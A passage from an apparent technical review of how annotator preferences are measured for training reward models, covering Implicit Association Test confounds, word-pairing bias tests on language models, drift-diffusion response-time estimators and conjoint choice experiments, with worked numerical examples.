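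In 2003, Mitchell, Nosek and Banaji tested participants with the names of Black athletes they liked and White politicians they disliked. Participants' responses favoured the White politicians when they sorted the names by race, but favoured the Black athletes when they sorted the same names by occupation. A fixed value for each named person could not produce both results. Race and occupation were perfectly confounded in these names, and the sorting rule determined which of the two affected the score.

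The stated criterion also affects annotators' choices, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness illustrate. The IAT experiment is only an analogy for the idea that an instruction to pick the "better" answer leaves the criterion open, so that the most obvious difference in a pair determines the choice. It is only an analogy because the experiment changed the labels on two keys and required participants to respond quickly.

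Salience is another confound. Rothermund and Wentura proposed in 2004 that IAT participants can simplify the combined tasks by grouping items according to how much they stand out. Unpleasant words stand out more than pleasant ones, and unfamiliar names more than familiar ones. When unpleasant words and unfamiliar names share a key, a participant can press it for anything that stands out, without relying on any association between the names and unpleasantness. They also obtained IAT effects that attitudes were unlikely to explain, using neutral categories that differed in salience.

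Greenwald, Nosek, Banaji and Klauer disputed this account in a reply the following year, arguing that the wider evidence for the IAT's validity supports interpreting its results as associations. The opposite scores of Korean American and Japanese American students rule out the possibility that one set of names stands out to everybody, but the salience account could still hold if each group finds the other's names unfamiliar. The two explanations can both be partly right, since evidence that salience can produce an IAT effect doesn't show that it produces every such effect.

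Annotators don't use the same key for two categories, as IAT participants do, so Rothermund and Wentura's mechanism doesn't apply to them directly. But they might still prefer a long answer, or one with a table, because it stands out. Swapping the left and right positions would not detect this, because the answer would stand out on either side. To detect it, developers would need pairs in which the better answer is only sometimes the one that stands out.

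### Language models that pair words

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the IAT to language models by replacing response times with a pairing task. A prompt might give the model two names, Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and ask it to write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of wedding words paired with Julia plus the share of office words paired with Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets 3 of 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of 7 office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. A perfectly stereotypical response scores 1, an even one scores 0 and a perfectly reversed one scores −1.

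Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19 of them. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black", although it had shown little bias on three standard tests. Because the task requires the model to assign each word to one of two groups, this response can't show whether its associations with "white" are unusually positive or its associations with "black" are unusually negative.

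Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, also found strong stereotypes when models had to pair words, but only mild ones when the same models rated their agreement with stereotypical sentences on a five-point scale. They interpret the gap as a difference between implicit and explicit bias, but they also changed the response format. In the pairing task, a model completes a sentence by picking two names from ten, five from each group. Picking at random would produce a stereotypical sentence 28% of the time, while a model that always chose "neutral" on the rating scale would score zero. Some of the gap could therefore appear even without implicit bias.

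Bai and colleagues compared relative and absolute decisions more directly. In the relative version, GPT-4 wrote profiles of two people and assigned them two tasks, such as leading a workshop on careers and leading one on home life. In the absolute version, it wrote one profile and answered yes or no to one assignment. The table shows its average rate of saying yes, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| | Favourable task | Unfavourable task |
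|---|---|---|
| Person from a marginalised group | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Person from the other group | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is less biased when it doesn't have to compare people. The four numbers also separate two patterns that are combined into one outcome when GPT-4 assigns two tasks to two people. GPT-4 approved favourable tasks slightly more often for people from marginalised groups. The bias was in the unfavourable tasks, which it was much less willing to give to people from the other group.

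The absolute version also lets a model answer yes for everyone, which it can't do when it must fill one management post. A relative test is therefore closer to hiring, while an absolute test is closer to advising one student on whether to study science. On the science question, GPT-4 answered yes for female students 91% of the time.

This experiment is better evidence that the format matters than of why it matters. The two versions differed in the type of response as well as the number of profiles. In the absolute version, GPT-4 also did a word-pairing task with both names before the yes-or-no question, so the comparison category was still in the prompt. The result comes from one model, which is now several generations old.

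The word-pairing scores helped predict GPT-4's relative decisions. In the fitted model, the chance of a decision against the marginalised group rose from 61% at a pairing score of 0 to 81% at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairs may have influenced the decision that followed.

Bai and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with human IAT scores, which are based on response times rather than word choices. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) address this problem by building networks of word associations for both people and models, so that the two can be compared on the same measure.

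In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-pairing test on newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times.

| | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
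| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. For GPT, Apsel and Jones compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the drop. The Claude result is easier to attribute to reasoning because they switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1.

Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking race with guilt and almost none on the one about skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest that the skin-tone result arises because "dark" and "light" also have positive and negative meanings unrelated to people. If so, the skin-tone test has its own confound, and part of its score doesn't reflect social bias. They also tested neutral words that usually appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no matching drop, so reasoning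 doesn't seem to weaken word associations in general. A plausible explanation is that reasoning gives the models' training against stereotypes more opportunity to affect the answer.

Language models gave the judgements in these experiments, so the results are more relevant to AI annotators than to human ones. The experiments did not involve judging answers to a prompt or training a reward model. Still, a developer who switches an AI annotator from choosing between answers to approving them one at a time, or turns on its reasoning, should check whether its labels on sensitive topics change. Similar changes altered the measured bias of some models in tests by Bai and colleagues and by Apsel and Jones.

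## Response time as a measure of preference strength

Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores are based on how quickly people sort words. The time an annotator takes to choose between two answers may also indicate how strong their preference is, because people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. If this holds for AI answers, developers could record response times with very little extra effort and use them to estimate preference strength from ordinary comparisons, without asking annotators for ratings or amounts.

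### The drift-diffusion model

Most work on this idea uses the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to explain both what people choose and how long they take. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts at an average rate v, the utility of answer A minus the utility of answer B, with random fluctuations. The annotator chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary, b, and B if it reaches −b. More cautious annotators have a higher b, so they need more evidence before they decide.

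If the random fluctuations have a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

mean time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

The function tanh is roughly equal to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. When the two answers are equally good, the mean time is b². The formula for choice probability is the Bradley-Terry model with the utility difference multiplied by 2b, so the drift-diffusion model gives the same choice probabilities and also predicts response times.

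If b is 1, raising v from 3 to 6 increases the choice rate only from 99.8% to almost 100%. But it halves the mean time, from 0.33 to 0.17, and that change is much easier to detect.

Response times can also distinguish strong preferences from caution. Choices depend only on the product of b and v, so an annotator with v = 3 and b = 1 chooses A as often as one with v = 1 and b = 3, but the second annotator takes nine times as long.

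A short argument shows how to calculate v. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. At the moment of decision the total is either b or −b, so on average it equals b times the average choice. Because the total grows by v per unit of time, its average must also equal v times the mean time. Therefore

v = b · (average choice / mean time)

With b = 1 and v = 3, the average choice is 0.995 and the mean time is 0.33, and dividing the first by the second gives 3, the value of v. Like choices, response times depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so they can't identify a constant added to all scores for a prompt.

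In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) based an estimation method on this ratio. They applied it to an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and raised estimates of how much people value later payments.

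### Training when each pair has one judgement

A developer usually has only one judgement of each pair, so the mean time is unknown. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, consider training a second model to predict it. With b = 1, the reward model could then minimise

loss = (choice − r · t)²

where r is the predicted utility difference and t is the predicted mean time. The problem is that any error in t carries over to r. If the true difference is 3 and the predicted time is 20% too long, the best fit is r = 2.5.

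Their solution adds a correction that uses the observed time, T, and a rough first estimate of the utility difference, r₀, for example from a Bradley-Terry fit:

loss = (choice − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²

If the predicted time is still 20% too long and r₀ is 10% too low, at 2.7, the best fit is now 2.95 instead of 2.5. The correction removes most of the error that the predicted time causes in the fit, and the remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

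Sawarni and colleagues also derive large-sample formulas for the accuracy of each method. The table gives their values for 1,000 judgements of a single pair, with b = 1.

| Utility difference | Choice rate | Mean time | Standard error using choices | Standard error using choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 | 6.4 | 0.08 |

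Response times add little when annotators often disagree but help greatly when nearly everyone makes the same choice. In the last row, the error from using choices alone is larger than the utility difference.

All tests of this method used simulated judgements. In the most realistic one, Sawarni and colleagues took prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a text-to-image dataset, and treated the scores of an existing reward model, PickScore, as the true utilities. They generated the choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model. Their loss recovered the utilities more accurately than the Bradley-Terry loss, which shows that it works when the drift-diffusion model is correct. The tests don't show whether people's response times follow that model.

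*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to reward models that use examples in their input to adapt to new types of annotator. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough for this adaptation and argues that adding response times solves the problem. It fixes the boundary at one half and assumes that several annotators share each set of preferences.

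### Using only the order of times

*ResponseRank* (December 2025) assumes only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons. A group might contain one annotator's judgements of answers of similar length. The method doesn't require an estimate of how much stronger a preference is when the annotator decides twice as fast.

Suppose an annotator makes three comparisons in 12, 20 and 45 seconds, and the reward model scores the chosen answers 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 higher than the rejected ones. The method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and puts an anchor with a fixed score of zero at the end. It then calculates the probability of this ranking, assuming that each place goes to one of the remaining items with probability proportional to e raised to its score difference. Here the probability is

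0.50 × 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.16

and the loss, −log of the probability, is 1.84. If the model swapped the differences for the fastest and slowest comparisons, the loss would rise to 3.27. The Bradley-Terry loss would stay the same, because it takes no account of which comparison was faster. The anchor discourages the model from scoring a rejected answer above the chosen one, since the difference would then be below zero. When a group contains only one comparison, the loss is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss.

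The first tests used five groups of simulated annotators that worked at different speeds. Each reward model learned from 50 comparisons, and the table shows how often it predicted new choices correctly.

| How the simulation produced choices and times | Bradley-Terry | Times ranked within groups | All times ranked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random error | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
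| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

When response times were ranked within groups, the method needed 61–83% as many comparisons as Bradley-Terry to perform equally well. The gain was smallest under the drift-diffusion model, where response times were the noisiest guide to preference strength. Ranking all times together was worse than ignoring them, because the method then treated differences in speed between groups as differences in preference strength.

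The method did much worse with real annotators' times. The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 pairs of AI answers, with four annotations per pair from a pool of 227 people, and records how long each annotation took. *ResponseRank* reports that response time performed poorly as a measure of strength when reward models were trained on these data, with comparisons grouped by annotator and text length. This may be because the recorded time also covers other tasks, such as rating the strength of the preference and writing a justification. An annotator with a strong preference might decide quickly and then spend several minutes explaining it.

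The same training method worked better when agreement between annotators replaced response time. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy was 3.0 percentage points higher than with Bradley-Terry, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the Bradley-Terry result. However, the Bradley-Terry model learned from one annotation per pair, while the agreement scores used all four, so using fewer pairs didn't mean using fewer human judgements. Using annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

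Further experiments trained policies for simulated robots and a driving task. They used differences in the true reward to measure preference strength, so they don't test response times either.

### Average utility from people who each choose once

Pooled comparisons rank answers by average win rate, which can differ from average utility when annotators want different things. Echenique and colleagues showed in May 2026 that response times can in theory solve this problem, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. They let each annotator have a different v but assume everyone has the same boundary.

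In the Pell Grant example, A won 57% of the votes although B was better on average by 0.6 units. Setting b to one half makes the choice formula match the one used in that example. The majority, who preferred A by 3 units, then takes 0.15 time units on average to decide, while the minority, who preferred B by 6 units, takes 0.08, which is almost twice as fast.

The ratio of average choice to mean response time still gives the wrong answer here. The pooled average choice is 0.145 and the pooled mean time is 0.124, which puts A ahead by 0.59 units. The ratio works only when everyone in the pool has the same utility difference.

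Echenique and colleagues instead give each vote a weight that depends on how long it took. They count the weight as positive for a choice of A and negative for a choice of B, and then average the results. With b = 1, the weights are:

| Response time | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the vote | 9 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

An annotator with no preference may decide quickly by chance, but is equally likely to choose either answer, so these votes cancel on average. A strong preference produces many fast votes for the same answer, which add up. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average of these weighted votes equals, in expectation, the average utility difference, whatever the mixture of preferences.

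The weights depend on the boundary b. Very fast decisions are rarer when b is higher, so the method estimates b from how often they occur. As the amount of data grows, the estimated average utility converges to the true one. Under these assumptions, a developer avoids the worst-case loss of average utility that Gölz and colleagues calculated for votes alone.

In simulations with up to 10 million judgements, the Bradley-Terry estimate's error stopped shrinking, while the new estimate's error kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on the same payment choices as the 2025 framework. In these data, 98 people made 13,793 choices between an amount from $0.50 to $9.50 today and $10 after a delay of a day to a year.

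They first fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and averaged the weights that people gave to money and delay. They then sampled up to 5,000 choices, ignoring who made each one, and estimated the average weights from them. They scored the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the estimated weights are in the same proportion as the averages. The similarity reached 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 without them.

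These similarities correspond to angles from the target of about 3.6 degrees with response times and 6.5 degrees without, so response times removed almost half of a small error. This is evidence that the method can work with real people. But each choice involved only two payments and a delay, which participants could take in at a glance. The data also contain no judgements of AI answers.

### What else makes annotators fast or slow

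Annotators must read two answers before choosing, and reading may take far longer than deciding. Suppose reading takes 60 seconds, and doubling the strength of a preference shortens the decision from 3.3 to 1.7 seconds. The total time then falls only from 63.3 to 61.7 seconds, a difference that ordinary variation in reading speed would easily hide.

Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and remove a constant delay, but leave random variation in delay between people to future work. For chatbot answers, they suggest including the effect of length in the drift model. Sawarni and colleagues' loss is fairly insensitive to small errors in the assumed delay. Neither approach fully deals with annotators who stop reading when they find a serious error, because reading time then depends on the preference as well as on length.

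Careless annotators are a more serious problem for the weighted votes. Someone who clicks without reading responds very quickly, and the method treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. Random clicks would cancel on average but add a lot of noise. If careless annotators tend to pick the longer answer, the method would greatly exaggerate the value of length. Careless clicks would also distort the estimate of b, which relies on the fastest responses.

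Differences in caution cause a related bias. When annotators have different boundaries, Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate of b converges to the lowest boundary in the population. Suppose the lowest is 1 and a more cautious annotator has a boundary of 2. If this annotator decides after 1 time unit, the vote should have a weight of 1.5, but the method gives it 0.16. The preferences of cautious annotators would count for too little. Estimating a separate boundary for each known group would help if people within a group are similarly cautious, but one choice per person isn't enough to estimate individual boundaries.

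Difficulty is also confounded with preference strength. The formula for v stays correct if some pairs have noisier evidence than others, as long as the boundary is the same, but a hard comparison may instead make evidence accumulate more slowly. An annotator might need several minutes to find an important mistake in a legal analysis but notice a spelling mistake immediately. The model would estimate a weak preference in the first case and a strong one in the second. Response times, too, can reflect how easy a difference is to notice, so they don't solve the problem of the typo and the dangerous medical advice that Whitfill and Slocum raised.

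This problem comes from applying the model to utility. As Echenique, Fallah and Jordan explain, researchers developed the model for tasks in which they could measure the strength of a stimulus objectively. Economists then replaced stimulus strength with the difference in utility. This is more plausible for two familiar snacks than for two long answers whose merits the annotator still has to discover.

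Attention also affects the drift. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan describe a version of the model in which the drift depends on which option a person is looking at. Annotators read one answer at a time, so reading order and answer length could influence both their choice and their speed. People may also start out leaning towards one option, for example because they like its format. They would then need less evidence to choose it, so a quick choice could reflect that leaning instead of a large difference in utility.

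Researchers have had little opportunity to measure these effects because, as Echenique and colleagues point out, standard alignment datasets don't record response times. MultiPref records them, but only for the whole annotation. A better test would have annotators choose before answering any other questions, record the time of that choice, and use pairs of similar length and difficulty. Researchers could then check whether faster choices go with stronger preferences on a separate measure, such as willingness to pay.

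## Choice experiments with designed attributes

Two chatbot answers usually differ in many ways at once, so an annotator's choice between them doesn't show which difference decided it. Market researchers had the same problem with products and dealt with it by designing the options themselves. In conjoint analysis, they describe each option as a set of attributes, such as price, brand and screen size, vary those attributes independently, and estimate from people's responses how much each one matters. When people respond by choosing between options, researchers also call the study a discrete choice experiment.

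According to Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, early studies of this kind asked people to give every product profile a preference score. Researchers later moved to choices, partly because shoppers pick one product from several rather than judging each one independently. That reason is weaker for chatbots, whose users normally see a single answer.

The usual analysis combines the Bradley-Terry formula with one more assumption, that an option's utility is a sum over its attributes:

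utility = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + …

Here x₁ is 1 if the option has the first attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight w₁ is the utility that this attribute adds.

### Separating accuracy from length

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1.5 and length a weight of 0.5, but the developer doesn't know this. In every pair the developer collects, one answer is long and accurate and the other is short and inaccurate. The utilities differ by 2, so annotators choose the long accurate answer 88% of the time. The developer can work back from 88% to 2, but many pairs of weights add up to 2:

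| Accuracy weight | Length weight | Long accurate chosen over short inaccurate | Short accurate chosen over long inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Collecting more pairs of the first kind would not narrow this down. In the last row, annotators care only about length, so a model trained to please them would write longer answers whether or not those answers were correct.

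Comparing a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one separates the effects of accuracy and length. If annotators choose the accurate answer 73% of the time, the effect of accuracy minus the effect of length is 1 in log-odds. Since the two effects add up to 2, the effect of accuracy is 1.5 and the effect of length is 0.5.

A handful of these reversed pairs is enough in principle but would give poor estimates. With 1,000 comparisons split evenly between the two kinds of pair, each weight has a standard error of about 0.09. If only 10 of the 1,000 are reversed, the standard error is 0.36, and a length weight of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from zero. A developer who relies on naturally occurring answers, in which good attributes often go together, may therefore learn little about each attribute's weight even from a huge dataset.

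The solution also depends on the assumption that length adds the same value to accurate and inaccurate answers. Suppose instead that accuracy alone adds 0.8, length alone subtracts 0.2, and an answer with both gets an extra 1.4 because readers like detail only when it is correct. The two choice rates would still be 88% and 73%. To detect this, the developer needs pairs that differ only in length. Annotators would choose the longer answer 77% of the time when both answers are accurate and 45% of the time when both are inaccurate. Under the simple sum, both rates would be 62%.

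Eleven attributes that can each be present or absent give 2,048 options and about two million pairs, so researchers show people only a small selection. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, explains that they choose it so that the attributes are uncorrelated or nearly so, which lets them estimate each attribute's effect separately. A small selection usually can't reveal every interaction between attributes, so researchers have to decide in advance which ones might matter.

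### Ratings of the same answers

The confound between accuracy and length comes from which answers the developer collected, so switching from comparisons to single-item ratings doesn't remove it. Suppose long accurate answers average 6 out of 7 and short inaccurate ones average 4. The 2-point gap could come from accuracy, length or any mixture of the two. If the developer also collects ratings of short accurate answers, which average 5.5, and long inaccurate ones, which average 4.5, the developer can work out that accuracy adds 1.5 points and length adds 0.5.

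Ratings can even add a confound. If hard questions tend to get longer answers, and annotators give lower scores to answers to hard questions, then length will appear to lower scores across the dataset. In a comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out. A developer who uses ratings can also remove this confound by collecting long and short answers to every prompt and analysing the score differences within prompts.

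### Opt-outs, anchors and best-worst choices

Choice experiments often include an option to reject every answer because designed attributes, like plain comparisons, don't give the utility scale a zero. Combined with the attribute weights, this option shows which attributes make an answer acceptable. Suppose "neither is acceptable" has a utility of 0, a short inaccurate answer has a utility of −1, accuracy adds 1.5, and length adds 0.5. A short accurate answer is then acceptable, with a utility of 0.5, but a long inaccurate answer is not, with a utility of −0.5.

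People may also pick "neither" because a choice is difficult, which makes pairs that are hard to compare look like pairs of bad answers. One remedy is to ask which answer is better and then whether the better one is acceptable, so that nobody can skip the comparison by opting out.

Health economists need a particular zero. They measure the benefit of treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the years a patient lives by the quality of those years, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Suppose choices between health states give full health a utility of 4, moderate pain 2.5 and severe pain 0.5. These numbers show that moderate pain is better than severe pain, but not whether a year in severe pain is worth having. If the experiment also offers death as an option, and the choices put it at 1, each state's value is

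value = (utility − 1) / (4 − 1)

Moderate pain then has a value of 0.5 and severe pain −0.17, which is worse than death. The method has trouble with people who refuse to choose death however bad the alternative is, because their choices rank death last but don't show how much worse they consider it than the other states.

Death is at least the same event in every question, whereas annotators' standards for "not acceptable" can shift. With chatbots, the closest thing to a fixed event may be the user getting no answer.

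In best-worst scaling, people see several options and pick the best and the worst. Picking A as the best of four answers and D as the worst determines the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. With nine answers, the two picks determine 15 of 36 pairs. Like ordinary comparisons, these picks avoid differences in how people use a rating scale, but they need an anchor to show whether any answer is good. In another version, people see one option and pick its best and worst features, such as its accuracy and its tone, which shows how the features of a single answer compare.

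### Taste and noise

Comparisons measure utility only relative to noise, so an attribute's estimated weight depends on both how much annotators care about it and how noisy their judgments are, as Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out in 1993. Suppose one group of annotators has the weights from the example and chooses the accurate answer in 88% and 73% of the two kinds of pair, while a second group chooses it in 73% and 62%. A standard analysis gives the second group weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They may care half as much about both attributes, or they may have the same tastes and judge with twice as much noise, perhaps because they were tired.

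Noise shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, so their ratio, which is 3 to 1 in both groups, is safer to compare. If a third group had weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 1.5 for length, noise alone couldn't explain the difference. Swait and Louviere's test for such differences first fits a model in which the groups have the same tastes but different amounts of noise, then checks whether giving each group its own tastes improves the fit.

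The same caution applies to annotation formats. If people judge more carelessly in one format, every attribute will appear to matter less in it, even if their values haven't changed.

### A test against real votes

All this assumes that people respond to invented options roughly as they would to real ones. Researchers can rarely check this, because they don't know what information people had when they made a real decision. An exception is Switzerland, where until 2003 some municipalities held secret ballots on immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted on applicants one at a time. Researchers can therefore put the same information into a survey.

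Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, surveyed 1,979 citizens of these municipalities. The invented applicants varied in seven attributes, including country of origin, education and language skills. Each respondent did ten tasks in one of five designs. The table shows how far each design's 21 estimated attribute effects were from the effects in the real votes. It also gives the correlation between the real applicants' rejection rates as predicted from the survey and from the votes.

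| What respondents saw and did | Average gap (percentage points) | Largest gap | Correlation | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | – |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
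| One applicant in a paragraph, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |

This experiment tests the number of options shown separately from the form of the response. The first and fourth rows differ only in how many applicants were on the screen, and showing two was better. The first and second rows differ only in the response, and accepting or rejecting each applicant was better than choosing one. The best design was therefore joint evaluation without a forced choice. Surprisingly, the design that looked most like the leaflets had the worst correlation.

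The designs differed most on country of origin. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia had rejection rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than those of similar Dutch applicants. The paired table reproduced this penalty almost exactly. When respondents saw one applicant described in a paragraph, no origin effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Hainmueller and colleagues think that respondents who saw two applicants paid more attention. Someone who accepts everyone without reading pulls every attribute's effect towards zero, and accepting everyone was more common when people saw one applicant at a time. However, respondents in the paired designs judged twenty applicants instead of ten, which by itself makes them less likely to accept everyone. A person who rejects 5% of applicants at random would have a 60% chance of accepting all ten applicants and a 36%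 chance of accepting all twenty. Respondents in the paired designs also spent about 60% more time on the tasks, but they had twice as many applicants to judge, so they spent less time on each.

Another possible explanation is that people find it easier to discriminate when they see two applicants, because they can tell themselves that they rejected the Turkish applicant because the other one spoke better German. They don't have that excuse when they see only one applicant. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations. If the second is right, the benefit of pairs may not extend to attributes that nobody is embarrassed about, such as the length of an answer.

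Forced choice overstated by 21 points the advantage that applicants born in Switzerland had over those who had lived there for 14 years. Years of residence are easy to compare across two columns, so this fits Nowlis and Simonson's finding that precise, comparable attributes gain weight in choices. However, one attribute in one study is weak evidence for it.

None of the designs predicted the overall rejection rate correctly. The paired table predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%. The forced-choice design fixes the rate at 50% regardless of respondents' opinions. A survey can therefore show what makes one applicant more acceptable than another and still give a badly wrong estimate of how many are acceptable. The rate at which annotators answer "neither is acceptable" may be wrong in the same way.

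The choice of respondents mattered as much as the design. When the researchers repeated the forced-choice version with students and staff at a university in Zurich, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.23, and the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared. Likewise, if annotators want different things from users, changing the question format cannot make them representative of those users.

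### What an average effect means

The Swiss effects are average marginal component effects. Each one is the average change in the chance of choosing (or here, rejecting) an option when one of its attributes changes. The average is taken over the option's other attributes, the alternatives and the respondents. In the accuracy and length example, if all four kinds of answer are equally common, accuracy adds an average of 31 percentage points to the chance that the annotator chooses an answer, and length adds 10.

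Political scientists disagree about how to interpret these averages. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that an average effect can point in the opposite direction from what the majority prefers. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the dispute, reproduces their example with five voters and four candidates:

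| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party. Yet if every candidate faces every other, the men win 14 of the 30 votes cast in their contests and the women win 16 of the 30 in theirs. The average effect of being a man is therefore −2/30, or about −7 percentage points. The effect is negative because the first three voters care mostly about party and rank men only one place higher than women on average, while the other two care mostly about gender and rank women two places higher.

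In their reply, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) argue that the average effect is what a student of elections should want to know. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a preference affects votes only if it is strong enough to outweigh the other differences. For example, most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else equal, but handedness would hardly change anyone's vote. The average effect would correctly be near zero, while the share of voters who prefer right-handed candidates would be large and a misleading guide to how handedness affects votes.

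According to Imai, the two sides agree about what the average effect is and disagree only about whether it is useful for studying elections. Researchers need the average effect to predict vote shares, but finding out what most voters prefer, other things equal, requires a different quantity, which usually has to come from a model of individual preferences.

The dispute matters for reward models because the average effect follows the same Borda rule as pooled comparisons. If "man" is replaced with "short" and "Republican" with "formal", most annotators prefer short answers when the tone is the same, but a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would on average score long answers higher. A developer who used those scores to set the assistant's default length, with the tone already fixed, would go against the preference of three out of five annotators.

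Bansak and colleagues' defence also relies on a limited notion of intensity. The rankings show that voters 4 and 5 put gender above party, but not how much they care about either. Votes had the same weakness in the Pell Grant example.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai emphasise that average effects also depend on the mix of options. Suppose accuracy had a weight of 6 instead of 1.5. Length would then have almost no effect on choices between an accurate and an inaccurate answer. Its average effect would be about 6 percentage points if half the answers were accurate and 12 points if all of them were, with its weight at 0.5 in both cases. As chatbots make fewer errors, length could therefore have more influence on annotators' choices even if their tastes stay the same.

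### Choice experiments about AI systems

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and made 11 choices between pairs of AI systems. Each system's description listed four of 11 ethical principles, such as "designed to be fair in operation".

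Privacy had the largest average weight (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16), measured against solidarity, which the researchers fixed at zero. These preferences are small. Replacing solidarity with privacy in one of two otherwise equal systems would raise its choice rate from 50% to 56%. The model also fit the data weakly. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the systems people chose was 51%, only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

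Few participants matched the averages. Carroll and colleagues divided people into four groups by their pattern of choices. One group, with 13% of participants, had a weight of 1.57 on privacy, and another, with 8%, had a weight of 2.08 on avoiding harm. These weights correspond to choice rates of 83% and 89%. A third group, with 32%, had moderate weights on almost every attribute. In the largest group, with 47%, every weight was 0.10 or less, and only the weight on responsibility was distinguishable from zero.

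Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust regulators to handle the details. But people who clicked at random or valued all the principles equally would also have weights near zero. An option to reject both systems, which the experiment lacked, might have shown whether these people would accept a system without the principles.

The differences between countries raise Swait and Louviere's problem. The privacy weight was 0.08 for Chinese participants and 0.37 for Australians. Carroll and colleagues confirmed that one set of weights didn't fit all four countries, but they note that differences in taste, noise or both could explain this. Australians gave privacy the most weight, while Chinese participants gave the most to fairness and transparency and much less to privacy. More noise would have shrunk the weights without reordering them, so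 tastes probably differ, but noise may account for part of the gap in the privacy weights.

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint studies on subjects such as immigration and housing, using language models in place of the participants. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of a real one and the same profiles that person had seen. The models often matched how frequently people chose each attribute and sometimes matched the direction of an effect. They did poorly on the size of effects, differences between groups and individual choices, and results varied from model to model.

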